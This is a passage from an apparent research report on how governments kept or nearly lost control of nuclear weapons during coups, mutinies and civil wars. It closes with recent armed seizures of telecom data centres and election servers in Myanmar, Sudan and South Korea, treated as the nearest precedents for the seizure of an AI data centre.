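The system leaves the force vulnerable to a first strike. With most of the warheads in one complex, an enemy that destroyed it or blocked its exits could disarm much of the force before crews had attached any warheads to missiles. To reduce this risk, China relied on deep tunnels and on secrecy about the locations and contents of the smaller stores. Central storage also meant constantly moving warheads by road and rail, which is when they are most exposed to theft and accidents. Keeping warheads apart from missiles also limited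 the missile force's expertise. In 1991, its own analysts complained that launch battalions had too little training with live warheads and that few engineers had ever inspected one.

Stokes suggested that such a centralised system might keep China's arsenal small. Pauly and Sagan doubted that anyone could tell whether security worries or nuclear doctrine explained its size, and the arsenal's later growth supports their caution. Outside estimates put it at about 250 warheads in 2013, and the US Defense Department put it at more than 600 in 2024. Keeping more missiles on alert and sending submarines on patrol with warheads aboard would reduce the role of central storage.

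### Counterbalancing and other coup-proofing

A government can also try to make its army less able to rebel. Political scientists call this coup-proofing. Its best-known form is counterbalancing, which means keeping rival armed forces so that none can seize power alone.

James Quinlivan's *Coup-Proofing* (1999) compares Iraq, Syria and Saudi Arabia, whose rulers had survived in a region where coups had once been common. He found that they gave sensitive posts to relatives and members of trusted communities, built a second army alongside the regular one, and set several security agencies to watch the soldiers and one another. They also funded these measures generously and encouraged regular officers to concentrate on their profession. The second army, such as Iraq's Republican Guard or the Saudi National Guard, only had to be strong enough near the capital to stop whichever units moved first,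 not to defeat the whole regular army. The study explains well how these regimes worked, but it can't show how often the same methods fail because Quinlivan chose three regimes that had survived.

In *Preventing Coups d'État* (2018), a statistical study of security forces in 110 countries between 1960 and 2010, Erica De Bruin found that counterbalancing the regular military with rival forces makes coup attempts more likely to fail, but she found no sign that it deters them. An attempt becomes more likely in the year after a ruler creates a rival force, apparently because regular officers resent the new force and fear losing money and status to it.

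The result fits Singh's view of a coup as a contest over expectations. Plotters can sound out colleagues in their own service, but they know less about officers in a presidential guard, who may lose their jobs if the army takes over. Some of those officers will resist, and everyone else can then see that the outcome is still open. Rulers who expect a coup have the most reason to build rival forces, which weakens the evidence. If counterbalancing does deter some plotters, the high risk of coups in the countries that use it could hide the effect.

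De Bruin's book *How to Prevent Coups d'État* (2020) adds case studies and describes a further risk: when a rival force resists, a coup that might have ended within hours can turn into prolonged fighting and sometimes into civil war. For a nuclear depot or a large data centre, that could be worse than a quick coup, because the guards could be caught between two armies for weeks instead of having one new government to obey. This is an inference, since De Bruin did not study such sites.

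Using a separate guard force at the site to counterbalance the army raises a similar problem. The guards make it harder for the army to enter, but Sagan argued in a 2004 article that adding guards can reduce security, partly because each new guard is another possible insider threat. A guard force also can't counterbalance the army if it reports to the army's own commander.

Coup-proofing also tends to weaken armies in war. Caitlin Talmadge showed in *The Dictator's Army* (2015) how leaders who fear their officers promote them for loyalty, restrict their training and keep them from talking to one another. Iraq fought better late in its war with Iran, after Saddam Hussein had relaxed some of these restrictions. Arceneaux notes that a ruler with nuclear weapons can keep his army weak and rely on a centrally managed arsenal to deter foreign enemies. But a weak army may leave the country militarily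 inferior to its neighbour, which on Arceneaux's own theory is a reason to give field commanders the ability to fire nuclear weapons early. The ruler could therefore have to trust his army with nuclear weapons sooner than if he had not weakened it.

### Pakistan, where the army is the custodian

All these methods are for governments that want to protect their weapons from the army. In Pakistan the army protects the weapons, and for much of the programme's history it has largely excluded elected politicians. The chapter on Pakistan in Sokolski and Tertrais is by Feroz Hassan Khan, a retired brigadier who worked for the organisation that runs the arsenal, so he is well informed but hardly neutral.

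By August 1988, when an air crash killed the military ruler Zia ul-Haq and several senior generals, Pakistan could assemble a few nuclear devices at short notice. General Mirza Aslam Beg, who took over the army, could have declared martial law but followed the constitution, under which the chairman of the Senate, Ghulam Ishaq Khan, became president. Ishaq Khan had been involved in the nuclear programme since the 1970s, and he took charge of it.

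Benazir Bhutto won the election that November, but she became prime minister only after accepting Beg's terms, which included staying out of the army's internal affairs. Arceneaux reports that she also agreed not to change nuclear policy. She later said that the president and the army never told her everything. Beg replied that the programme's two leading scientists had briefed her in full. Even by his account, she shared decisions with two other people, and the president had the last word.

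In July 1993, after months of feuding between Pakistan's president, Ghulam Ishaq Khan, and its prime minister, Nawaz Sharif, the army chief, General Abdul Waheed, pressed both men to resign. Ishaq Khan did not trust the interim government, so he gave Waheed responsibility for the nuclear weapons programme and all its documents. Army headquarters had never held either before. Feroz Khan concedes that the transfer removed the programme from the oversight of elected representatives, but thinks that the president was right in hindsight.

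In the following years, Pakistan's army had the files but no legal authority over the scientists, who could take matters to the president, the prime minister or the army chief. One of the scientists, A. Q. Khan, ran an international network that sold nuclear technology to other states. Feaver concludes that a system able to produce that network "was not a healthy system".

Pakistan's present system of nuclear control dates from the end of the 1990s. The army created the Strategic Plans Division (SPD) in December 1998 to manage all nuclear matters. In April 1999 the army chief, Pervez Musharraf, proposed placing a National Command Authority above the SPD, in which the prime minister, cabinet ministers and service chiefs would decide by consensus. Nawaz Sharif, then in his second term as prime minister, agreed in principle but asked his foreign minister to examine the plan, because he feared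 that the army would gain a permanent role in security policy. Musharraf overthrew him in October and announced the Authority the following February. Parliament approved the arrangement in 2010, and the prime minister now chairs the Authority.

That chairmanship gives the prime minister formal authority. Arceneaux concludes that military commanders control nuclear use in practice, and Tertrais writes that few people doubt it. A month after the 1999 coup, Defense News' *Pakistan Coup Underscores Nuclear Dimension* (1999) argued that without coded locks the prime minister's power to order a launch was "merely symbolic". Pakistan has since fitted locks that need a twelve-digit code, according to a former head of the SPD. The locks do not solve the problem, because the armed forces manage the codes and, according to Arceneaux, can use the weapons without them in an emergency.

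Pakistan's 27th constitutional amendment, passed in November 2025, wrote more of the army's position into law by creating the post of Chief of Defence Forces. The post goes automatically to the serving army chief, according to *Major judicial and constitutional reforms*, a briefing by the European Union's asylum agency (EUAA). Field Marshal Asim Munir, the current army chief, now ranks above the heads of the navy and air force, formerly his equals, and has full command of the Strategic Plans Division (SPD), according to Chatham House's *Pakistan's 27th constitutional amendment moves it one step closer to authoritarian rule* (2025).

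The amendment also abolished the post of chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff Committee and created a commander of the National Strategic Command. ARY News' *27th Constitutional Amendment explained* reports that the prime minister appoints this commander from the army, on the army chief's recommendation. Changes to the Army Act followed. In a text from the National Assembly of Pakistan, the chapter that used to cover the joint chairman now has the new commander's title as its heading, and The Express Tribune reports that nobody can challenge the commander's appointment in court. It is less clear how the new command and the SPD will divide the work.

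The prime minister chairs the National Command Authority under separate legislation, so he appears to keep his formal role in a decision to use nuclear weapons. However, he now has less choice over who would carry it out. His main remaining influence is over the appointment of the army chief, which the president makes on the prime minister's advice under the draft described in Dawn's *How does the 27th Constitutional Amendment Bill change the military leadership structure?* That influence is weaker than it looks because a five-star officer such as Munir now keeps his rank and uniform for life and, according to JURIST's *Pakistan dispatch* (2025), a field marshal has lifelong immunity from arrest and prosecution.

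As far as outsiders know, Pakistan has never lost a warhead, despite a coup, a fatal air crash and repeated changes of government, though Feaver warns that the absence of reported incidents proves little in so secretive a programme. Even a perfect record would show only that the weapons are securely held. Civil control depends on who decides whether to use them, and if the generals would decide, Pakistan does not have it. Parliament's approval of the amendment does not establish civil control either, because a legislature can lawfully give that control up to the army chief.

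The difference would matter most if the army split. The SPD had more than 20,000 guards by 2013, which should deter militants and would certainly deter politicians, but the guards belong to the same chain of command as the officers who might rebel. In 1995 the army arrested 40 officers over a plot led by a major general with alleged links to Islamist groups. In 2013 Pauly and Sagan asked what would happen if officers like these ever replaced the high command, given how much authority the army chief already had over the weapons. The amendment has since increased that authority.

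## When governments have nearly lost control of weapons sites

Pakistan's army has not split since it took charge of the nuclear weapons, so nobody knows what its guards would do if it split. Other nuclear states have had a mutiny, an uprising or a coup close to a weapons site. In the most closely studied case, four French generals seized Algiers in April 1961 while technicians were preparing a nuclear device for a test at Reggan, in the Algerian Sahara. Tertrais's chapter on the case in Sokolski and Tertrais draws on memoirs, interviews, a leaked classified report and information from France's atomic energy commission.

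### The generals' coup and the device at Reggan

Charles de Gaulle returned to power in 1958 with the help of officers who expected him to keep Algeria French. By early 1961 he had disappointed them. In January, 75 per cent of French voters approved self-determination for Algeria, and in April he spoke of a sovereign Algerian state. He also wanted a nuclear force, but few of the officers fighting in Algeria were interested in one. General Edmond Jouhaud, who was among those officers, had asked in 1958 how an atomic bomb was supposed to help them pacify the country.

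On the night of 21 April 1961, Jouhaud and Generals Maurice Challe, Raoul Salan and André Zeller took over Algiers. About 25,000 troops, roughly 5 per cent of the French forces in Algeria, supported them, so the coup could succeed only if many more joined.

The device at Reggan was for France's fourth nuclear test. An order of 30 March had set it for 24 April or later, but the technicians needed more time and the date had slipped to 1 May.

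Colonel Celerier, who ran the base, answered to the special weapons command in Paris for nuclear testing and to the army's Sahara command for local defence and public order. The Sahara command was still in Algiers because its planned move to Reggan had not yet happened. General Jean Thiry, the head of the special weapons command, was in charge of the test and answered to the defence ministry and the atomic energy commission. The divided command and the base's dependence on Algiers for its supplies, which came by air, did not matter while Algiers obeyed Paris.

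De Gaulle learned of the coup early on Saturday 22 April. He met his prime minister at nine, and at 11:30 Paris was in contact with Reggan. Jean Bellec, an officer at the base, remembered that the commanders there decided at once to test on 24 April. But a document from the atomic energy commission indicates that on Saturday officials were only considering a test as soon as possible, and that the formal order to test on 24 April or later came on Sunday.

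According to Yves Rocard, one of the founders of the French nuclear programme, Challe telephoned Thiry, a fellow air force general who knew him well, and asked him not to set off his "little bomb" but to "keep it for us, it will always be useful". Thiry reportedly answered, "Yes, yes, we'll see."

On Sunday afternoon, news reached the base that General Gustave Mentré, who commanded the French forces in the Sahara, had joined the rebels. His headquarters ordered every unit in the region, including the base at Reggan, to obey Challe. Celerier's superior for public order was now telling him to follow the rebels, while his superiors for testing wanted the device fired. The base's news bulletins quoted both Paris and Algiers. Some soldiers on site openly sympathised with the coup, and Celerier kept the armoured units out in the desert on the pretext of an exercise.

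Some witnesses say that Thiry sided with the rebels for a day and then changed his mind, and others say that he was deliberately vague with Challe. He had a reason to wait, because tests had to take place at dawn and the forecast was bad for Monday but better for Tuesday. Pierre Billaud, the atomic energy commission's chief representative at Reggan, suspected that Thiry also used the forecast as a pretext while he waited to see who would win. If so, he was behaving like the officers Singh interviewed in Ghana. The civilian scientists urged him to go ahead with the test. Jean Viard, who led the technical team, feared that the rebels would use the device as a bargaining chip against Paris. Billaud recalled that the president's office intervened twice to hurry the test, when one approval was normally enough.

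On Monday 24 April, Viard sent the heavily guarded official convoy to the test tower with nothing on board. An engineer drove the nuclear part of the device there in a Citroën 2CV, a small car. Another witness says the car was chosen more for its soft suspension. At three the next morning, the Reggan base cut its lines to Algiers so that Paris, not the rebels, would announce the test. The device exploded at 6:05. Nobody at the base knew that the four generals had given up about four hours earlier.

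The explosion was much weaker than planned. The leaked report gives several values between 0.7 and 1.2 kilotons (a kiloton is the force of 1,000 tonnes of TNT), while the designers had expected between 6 and 18. That is 4 to 20 per cent of the intended yield, depending on the figures used, and Billaud put it at 5 per cent. The step that starts the nuclear reaction had gone wrong. There are two accounts of why, and in both the test failed because it was rushed. The analyst Jean-Damien Pô writes that technicians had not finished preparing this step when the order came from Paris. Billaud blames the heat and a sandstorm, and says that Thiry would normally have postponed the test in such weather.

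### The dispute over the motive

Donald Brennan, who introduced the episode to the literature on nuclear security, wrote in 1968 that France had fired the device to keep the rebels from capturing it. His source was an unnamed senior official in the French nuclear establishment. This became the popular version, and Arms Control Wonk (2012), a blog on nuclear weapons, retells it as a race by French scientists to explode the device before the generals could get it. The terrorism expert Brian Jenkins had also repeated the story, but after asking former French officials about it, he wrote in a 2008 book that it had "never happened".

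Tertrais thinks that both are wrong, and that de Gaulle brought the test forward to show the army and the world that he was still in charge. Three men who had worked closely with de Gaulle told the journalist Pierre Abramovici this in the 1990s. De Gaulle also expected the coup to last at most three days, so a test on 24 April would have taken place during it. Tertrais adds that a president who feared the device would be captured would have had it destroyed immediately. He accepts that people at the base did fear this, and that their fear influenced Thiry's final decision.

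Gregory Giles, who comments on the cases in the same volume, objects that de Gaulle in practice ordered the test as soon as possible. But Giles finds no sign that the French government sent loyal troops to Reggan, prepared to bomb the site or told the scientists to wreck key parts of the device. He concludes that the government acted hastily but not desperately.

The date of the test doesn't show whether de Gaulle wanted to make a show of authority or to keep the device out of rebel hands. The technicians had wanted until May, so 24 April was probably about the earliest possible day for either purpose. The lack of other precautions is better evidence, and it suggests that capture was not his main worry. The three witnesses' accounts support the same conclusion, although one of them, the former defence minister Pierre Messmer, is unreliable. In 1992 he claimed that he had ordered the planned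 date to stand without consulting de Gaulle, and that he knew of no rebel pressure against the test. Tertrais is probably right about de Gaulle, and Brennan's version fits Viard and his colleagues better than the president. If de Gaulle did want to impress the rebels, the test came too late. They had already lost, mainly because so little of the army had joined them.

### How close the rebels came

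Tertrais doubts that the device was really at risk. The rebels never controlled the base, and they needed their few reliable regiments to hold the coastal cities. They also seem to have thought of the device only after the coup began. Billaud's plane had to land in Algiers on its way to Reggan, where a rebel unit checked his papers and let him fly on. The head of the rebels' radio station later recalled hearing on the first evening that the device was in a warehouse at the port of Algiers, and then that it had already gone south. Even if the rebels had captured the device, they could not have used it as a weapon, because it was a test device that worked only with the equipment at the tower.

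The rebels might still have used the device as a political threat, so Reid Pauly and Scott Sagan, writing in Sokolski and Tertrais, are less reassured. They think that the fate of the device depended on Thiry, who "actively considered" the rebels' request. Giles isn't sure that Thiry delayed at all. The order from Paris arrived on Sunday, Thiry had apparently made up his mind by Monday morning, and the device may not have been ready any sooner. Thiry's career doesn't seem to have suffered. According to The Conversation's *France struggled to relinquish Algeria as a nuclear test site archives reveal*, he was in charge of France's nuclear test sites from 1963 to 1969, so the French government either believed that he had been stalling Challe or forgave him.

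Of the four parts of control, the rebels came closest to the capacity to deny. They could have cut off the base's supplies and, if Thiry had agreed, stopped the test. They were far from having the capacity to use the device. If the coup had succeeded, they would have gained custody without a fight, because the troops at Reggan would have come under their command along with the rest of the army.

### China in 1966 and 1967

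Mao Zedong himself started the disorder in China when he launched the Cultural Revolution in 1966 and encouraged young Red Guards to attack officials he considered disloyal to the revolution. According to Mark Stokes's chapter in Sokolski and Tertrais, engineers at the nuclear weapons factory in Qinghai province had split into rival factions by September. In October, the missile force fired a missile with a live 12-kiloton warhead over populated areas, and the warhead exploded as planned in the western desert. Some observers thought this test was unauthorised, but Nie Rongzhen, who led the weapons programme, later called it a "somewhat risky assignment". He evidently knew about it in advance, even if radicals had pushed him into it.

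In January 1967, a radical group led by Mao's nephew tried to occupy some of China's nuclear facilities, and Nie had it intercepted. Wang Enmao, the military commander of Xinjiang, threatened to take over the Lop Nor test site unless Mao restrained the Red Guards. (Stokes dates this threat to February 1967, Tertrais to about December 1966.) In February, a faction from the weapons factory helped occupy a newspaper building in Qinghai's capital. Soldiers retook it and killed 169 civilians. In March, Premier Zhou Enlai authorised martial law in the province and the army took control of the factory. By 17 June, things had calmed down enough for China to test its first hydrogen bomb.

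Wang is harder to judge than Challe. He threatened to seize a nuclear site, which no officer may do under civilian control. But he wanted to protect it from the Red Guards, whom Mao, the head of the ruling party, was encouraging, and Lop Nor might well have been safer in his hands. The Red Guards could claim Mao's blessing, while Nie and Zhou held the relevant offices, so a guard at the factory would have struggled to tell who spoke for the lawful government.

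Tertrais sees a closer parallel with Reggan, writing that political turmoil also led China to detonate a device hurriedly in 1967. He lists a test that December as a probable failure caused by haste. He relies on Leonard Spector's 1987 book, but elsewhere he corrects the book for supposing that the rebels had controlled Reggan. Stokes doesn't mention a hurried test, so the claim needs better evidence.

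Mao's defence minister and chosen successor, Lin Biao, caused another scare in October 1969 by putting the army on higher alert against the Soviet Union. He apparently did so without asking Mao, who was furious. Stokes suggests that the prospect of a rival taking control of nuclear weapons "may have been" disturbing to Mao. Peter Feaver, summarising the chapter, says Mao did see the alert as a bid for the weapons, but the evidence supports only Stokes's more cautious version.

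### Baku in 1990 and the hurried withdrawals

In January 1990, the Soviet Union was losing control of Azerbaijan. Nationalists reportedly tried to take nuclear weapons stored near the capital, Baku. They are commonly called the Popular Front, a loose movement whose leaders did not control all of its members. In Sokolski and Tertrais, Nikolai Sokov combines three accounts of the attempt.

- The Russian journalist Mikhail Khodarenok wrote that attackers captured the commander of a unit that held nuclear weapons for air defence and exchanged fire with his men. They failed to take the weapons, partly because the unit had dug trenches beforehand on orders. Nobody has independently confirmed this.
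- A participant told Sokov in 1991 that bombers had come to fly weapons out to Russia. A crowd, mostly women, children and old men, blocked the runway, and the base heard that armed men were on their way. One aircraft fired its cannon into the concrete, the crowd scattered and the bombers took off. Someone from a different agency confirmed the outline.
- The writers Andrew and Leslie Cockburn describe a 24-hour battle at a naval base that stored nuclear torpedoes. Sokov doubts that there were any such torpedoes in the Caspian, where the Soviet navy had no major enemy.

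Some of these accounts may describe the same event. The runway story is the best supported, but it shows only that soldiers expected an attempt on the weapons.

There is better evidence that the government then secretly withdrew short-range nuclear weapons from almost all the non-Russian republics, during 1990 and perhaps into early 1991. Sokov believes that by spring 1991 they remained only in Russia, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine. The withdrawal was a sensible response to Baku, and it came just in time, because by the autumn of 1991 Soviet officials no longer thought they could remove weapons from Ukraine or Kazakhstan without local consent.

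The withdrawals were so fast that officers often sent weapons to whichever store was nearby or had room, and some stores ended up with more warheads than their safety limits allowed. Resolving this took about 15 years. Record-keeping also suffered. According to Giles, Russia did not thoroughly inventory the short-range weapons withdrawn in 1992 until 1996, after rumours that Chechen rebels had acquired portable ones.

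By 1992, the people looking after Russia's nuclear material had become a risk themselves. Prices rose by an estimated 2,200 per cent that year, and state funding almost collapsed. The same year, an insider stole weapons-grade material with no buyer in mind, and the authorities discovered the loss only by accident. Theft by a poor employee differs from seizure by a faction, but a faction could also recruit someone the state no longer pays properly.

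### Incirlik in 2016 and the Wagner mutiny

Bennett Ramberg points out in *Nuclear weapons in civil war zones* (The Jordan Times) that rebel aircraft flew from Incirlik, a Turkish air base, during Turkey's failed coup of July 2016, while the United States was storing dozens of nuclear weapons there. Afterwards the Turkish authorities arrested the base's Turkish commander, and the Americans relied on generators for several days because the base had no outside power.

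The American guards had no reason to hesitate as Thiry may have done, because their orders came from Washington and neither side in Turkey claimed the right to command them. But they were vulnerable because they depended on a host country whose own forces had split. Power and supplies would have mattered much more if the fighting had lasted for weeks. Ramberg quotes Robert Peurifoy as saying, "Either you keep custody or you should expect a mushroom cloud." Peurifoy was an engineer who helped design early weapon locks but would not rely on them.

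In June 2023, the Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary company, occupied a military headquarters in the southern city of Rostov-on-Don and sent a column towards Moscow. The column turned back within about a day. Kyrylo Budanov, Ukraine's head of military intelligence, later claimed that some Wagner fighters had reached a nuclear storage site. American officials said that they couldn't corroborate this and had seen no sign of weapons at risk. Budanov had an interest in making the Russian arsenal look badly guarded, because Ukraine was at war with Russia. The mutiny is weak evidence about the security of Russia's nuclear weapons, but it shows how fast an armed column can move through a nuclear state when most of the army stands aside.

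### Conditions that put control at risk

Five conditions turn up repeatedly in these crises and in those of Moscow in August 1991 and Ukraine in 1992.

| Condition | Cases that support it | A case where it was weak or absent |
|---|---|---|
| Two claimants giving orders | Reggan, Moscow, Ukraine, and China less clearly | Baku, where the soldiers knew whom to obey |
| Split chains of command | Reggan, Ukraine | Moscow, where the plotters were at the top of the existing chain |
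| Dependence on a region the government doesn't firmly hold | Reggan, Baku, Ukraine, and Incirlik briefly | Moscow |
| Unpaid or divided custodians | Reggan and China (divided), Russia in 1992 (unpaid) | Incirlik, with its American guards |
| Improvised fixes | Reggan, Baku | Incirlik, where no emergency removal is known |

No faction in any of the table's cases is known to have ended up with a nuclear weapon it could use, so the table can't show which conditions would be enough to cause a real loss. Improvised fixes differ from the other four because they respond to a crisis, though they can make it worse. For example, moving a weapon away from danger exposes it on the way. Pauly and Sagan quote an American energy official on the risk of relying on guards at that point: "Once the firefight starts, it is a crapshoot."

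Having two claimants looks like the most serious of the five. At Baku, the soldiers apparently faced an armed attack and a hostile crowd, but they agreed on who was in command and kept the weapons. At Reggan, nobody attacked the base, but for a day or so the outcome may have depended on one general's judgement. These are only two cases, and the Baku accounts are shaky, but the comparison fits Singh's theory of coups.

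Feaver argues in Sokolski and Tertrais that rivals want nuclear weapons even when they can't use them, because custody and control of the weapons visibly show who is in charge and so become the symbol of governing authority. This would explain why Challe asked Thiry to keep a device that the rebels could not have used in battle. De Gaulle also understood the connection. In 1962 he proposed that voters elect the president directly, and Tertrais thinks he did so partly because he believed he needed that legitimacy to have sole authority over nuclear weapons.

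Feaver tentatively suggests that foreign governments could announce that nobody can succeed as a new ruler without keeping the nuclear weapons safe, which would give claimants a reason to look after them. But he notes that in August 1991 such a policy would have obliged the United States to recognise the Soviet plotters as the government, since they temporarily controlled the arsenal. It would also make nuclear sites more attractive to anyone planning a coup.

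### Good custodians or good luck

Scholars known as nuclear optimists expect new nuclear states to recognise how dangerous the weapons are and guard them carefully. They also expect most reported near misses to look less alarming on closer inspection. Pessimists expect complicated organisations to make mistakes under pressure, whatever their procedures, and think luck has prevented some of the worst outcomes.

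The optimists can point to a clean record and to people who did their jobs. Thiry eventually fired the device, and Nie stopped the radicals who were heading for his facilities. Ramberg, who is not an optimist, also counts French Algeria, the Cultural Revolution and the Soviet collapse among the cases in which security held. He says that the attempted coup against Gorbachev caused no loss of control over the arsenal, but that is true only if control means keeping the weapons from outsiders, because Gorbachev himself was cut off from the command system for about three days.

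Pauly and Sagan propose a better test than the final result: how close a crisis came to disaster, whether planning or luck prevented it, and what the organisation learned.

At Reggan, planning did little to protect the device. It was protected because it was useless without the tower, but it isn't clear whether the designers intended this as a safeguard or found it convenient. Giles thinks the French kept control by luck rather than design. At Baku, the trenches were a real precaution, if Khodarenok is right, but firing an aircraft's cannon near a crowd was improvised. The Soviet government learned from Baku, since it removed most of the exposed weapons within about a year. China probably learned something too, if its later preference for central storage was partly a response to the Cultural Revolution. At Incirlik, the separate American chain of command was deliberate and seems to have worked.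 The evidence therefore favors the pessimists on France and the optimists on Incirlik, and partly supports each side on Baku.

The clean record itself proves little, because there are so few cases. Take seven crises: Reggan, China, Baku, Moscow, Ukraine, Incirlik and the Wagner mutiny. Suppose that in each there was the same independent chance *q* of a faction gaining a weapon it could use. This is a simplification, since some of these crises were clearly more dangerous than others. The chance of getting through all seven without such a loss is

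(1 − *q*)⁷.

If *q* is 10 per cent, the chance of a clean record is about 48 per cent. Even if *q* is 35 per cent, a clean record would happen about one time in twenty. Seven successes therefore do not rule out a risk that no government would knowingly accept.

The testimony is also a problem because many witnesses had something to protect. Mentré, who had sent out orders to obey Challe, reportedly claimed at his trial that he had helped ensure the test took place. *France* (Pelopidas, 2019), a study of how the country commands its nuclear forces, explains why such accounts are hard to check. Officials who describe nuclear control are also trying to deter enemies and reassure the public, and they may feel a duty to hide its weaknesses. As more books appear, readers can also lose sight of how few original witnesses there were. In the case of Reggan, Billaud wrote memoirs and was also the source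 for parts of an earlier history of the French bomb and for much of what Tertrais says about the mood at the base.

Jenkins's French officials had reason to play the story down, while Budanov, and perhaps some of those who described the fighting in Baku, had reason to exaggerate. For France, at least, documents might one day settle what happened, but Tertrais found no details of the episode in the presidential archives open to him. Pelopidas notes that a 2008 French law lets the government keep papers on making and handling nuclear weapons secret forever.

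## Armed seizures of data centres and servers

Soldiers have entered computing sites in at least three political crises since 2021, the nearest known cases to the seizure of an AI data centre. In Myanmar, they raided telecom data centres during a military coup. In Sudan, a paramilitary force took over similar sites during a civil war. In South Korea, a president attempting a self-coup sent troops to the election commission's servers. Reporters spoke to people who knew about these events within weeks or months, and South Korean officers have testified in parliament and in court. The evidence is therefore fresher than for Reggan, although most witnesses in Myanmar and Sudan would not give their names.

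### Myanmar, February 2021

When the army overthrew Aung San Suu Kyi's elected government on 1 February 2021, Myanmar had four mobile operators. Telenor was Norwegian and Ooredoo was Qatari. The state owned Myanma Posts and Telecommunications, and the army had a stake in the fourth, Mytel, alongside a Vietnamese company, according to International Crisis Group's *Myanmar's Military Struggles to Control the Virtual Battlefield* (2021). The army was about to shut down Mytel's network.

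Soldiers broke into data centres across the country overnight and cut internet cables, according to Reuters, which saw photographs of the damage from employees at three firms. An eyewitness and a second person cited in The Japan Times said the soldiers arrived with rifles and wire cutters, ordered technicians at gunpoint to switch off the internet, and then cut wires without knowing what they were for. Staff at one data centre resisted, and a source with second-hand knowledge told Reuters that soldiers held them at gunpoint and smashed monitors to threaten them.

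Most of the internet was working again within hours. After that, the army relied mainly on orders to the companies. The communications ministry told providers to block Facebook on 3 February and Twitter and Instagram on 5 February, citing a section of the existing telecommunications law. On 6 February it ordered all mobile operators to shut down their data networks. By 2 p.m., connectivity had fallen to 16 per cent, according to *Myanmar*, a statement by the free-expression campaign group ARTICLE 19.

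Telenor complied, citing its obligations under local law and the safety of its employees. In giving the first reason, it treated an instruction from the ministry as law five days after the army had overthrown the government that the ministry served. This fits Luttwak's account, since the order came from the usual office. The second reason would probably have been enough by itself after the raids. Four sources also told Reuters that Telenor and Ooredoo executives who protested were warned to keep quiet or lose their companies' licences. Another source said that if a firm refused, soldiers could "just come in with guns and cut the wires". Telenor sold its Myanmar business in 2022 and left the country, but the network stayed there under a new owner.

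The army also inherited surveillance equipment. In the months before the coup, the communications ministry, whose decision-makers were former military officials, had ordered telecom companies and internet providers to install technology that would let the authorities listen to calls and read messages without the companies' help. Telenor warned publicly in December 2020 that Myanmar's laws did not protect customers well enough for this. The elected government's budget papers showed that it planned to spend about US$4 million on such equipment, although Reuters could not establish what part senior civilians had played in the order. Some firms had still not installed the full system months after the coup. Where the system did work, the army did not need to raid the companies, because control of the ministry gave it access.

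Blocking parts of the internet was much harder than switching it all off. Protesters got round the blocks with free software, and International Crisis Group found that the army lacked the money and skilled people to build filters like China's. Crisis Group expected the junta to have trouble hiring local experts because so many people opposed the coup. In March the army cut mobile data altogether, and by May it was setting up a restricted network that carried only approved applications. Because the economy needed the internet, the junta soon began telling operators to unblock some apps, starting with those of local banks.

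### Sudan, February 2024

War between Sudan's army and the Rapid Support Forces (RSF), a paramilitary group, began in April 2023. By February 2024 the RSF held most of the capital, Khartoum, including the headquarters of the three main telecom companies: Kuwaiti-owned Zain, South African-owned MTN and state-owned Sudani, part of the Sudatel group. Many government officials had moved to Port Sudan, an army-held city on the Red Sea.

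Accounts of when the blackout began differ by up to three days. The #KeepItOn coalition, which campaigns against internet shutdowns, cited traffic data in a statement on Global Voices showing that MTN and Sudatel failed between 4:15 and 4:30 p.m. on 2 February. A statement carried by allAfrica dates the RSF's raid to 4 February and says that all communications in the country stopped that day. Reuters' *Sudanese left in the dark by RSF-imposed telecoms blackout* (2024) cites four industry sources who said the RSF began shutting networks down on 5 February and finished two days later.

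The traffic data are the best evidence on timing, and they show that Zain went offline only late on 6 February. Sudan Tribune's *Sudan experiences widespread internet outage amidst war and accusation* (2024) also found Zain partly working on 5 February, so the claim of a total blackout from 4 February must be wrong. The industry sources may have been describing later stages of the shutdown. However, traffic data cannot show who caused the shutdown.

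The RSF denied responsibility. One of its officials told Sudan Tribune that the army was to blame and had been ordering cuts in several states for months. A second RSF source told Reuters that the group had nothing to do with the outages. But the four industry sources blamed the RSF, as did Zain's managing director, Al-Fateh Erwa, who spoke under his own name. The RSF also held the buildings. The denial is hard to believe, even though the companies probably wanted to stay on good terms with the government.

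According to the industry sources, RSF soldiers had threatened a blackout unless engineers restored service to Darfur, the western region that the RSF controlled, which had been cut off for months. The RSF said the army had ordered the companies to disconnect Darfur. Zain said it had told the RSF that the causes were technical faults and broken fibre cables, which nobody could repair during the fighting. An industry official also mentioned a lack of fuel. Soldiers could force engineers in Khartoum to shut down a network, but if the companies were right, no threat could have made those engineers restore service to Darfur, because that required repairing cables in a war zone hundreds of kilometres away.

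The RSF came better prepared than the soldiers in Myanmar. According to the statement on allAfrica, they directed the companies' engineers at gunpoint to cut off service and had their own technicians present to make sure it was done. The #KeepItOn coalition adds that the RSF sabotaged some of Zain's equipment and threatened to destroy more if the companies disobeyed.

Many Sudanese had come to depend on electronic wallets because the war had closed off other ways of paying. Without a network they could not buy food or receive money from relatives abroad. A volunteer in Bahri said the community kitchens there had only a week to ten days of supplies left when the blackout began. Port Sudan, the government's refuge, still depended on machines in a city that its enemy held, and it lost its internet completely twice on 6 February.

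On 12 February Sudani started running a substitute data centre in Port Sudan, which restored its service in most cities, though some users still had trouble connecting. Sudan Tribune's *Sudan's internet partially restored* (2024) calls the site both a temporary data centre and a backup centre, so it isn't clear how much of it existed before the raid. Zain and MTN had not yet restored full service. The Internet Society puts the whole disruption at 107 days, which would mean it lasted until mid-May. It gives Sudatel 53 per cent of the internet market and MTN 21 per cent, so Sudani's recovery mattered more than either rival's would have.

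Sudan Tribune's sources took the quick recovery as further evidence against the RSF. Their inference is reasonable, because if moving the work out of Khartoum fixed the problem, the cause was probably at the Khartoum sites and not army orders to the companies. But this does not prove who gave the instruction inside those buildings.

### South Korea, December 2024

South Korea's National Election Commission is an independent body based in Gwacheon, just south of Seoul. President Yoon defended his 3 December 2024 declaration of martial law partly by alleging election fraud, and he expected to find the evidence on the commission's servers.

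When the Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office on 4 April 2025, it found that he had told his defence minister to send troops to inspect the commission's computer systems (unofficial translation in Korea Pro's *Full text*, 2025). Soldiers went to the headquarters, restricted access, took the mobile phones of the staff on duty and recorded the systems. The Korea Times (2025) printed an image, supplied by a parliamentary committee, of troops photographing the servers. The court did not say that anyone copied or removed a server. It ruled that the troops had carried out a search and seizure without a warrant and had infringed the commission's independence. It also held that suspicions of fraud did not amount to the kind of crisis that permits martial law.

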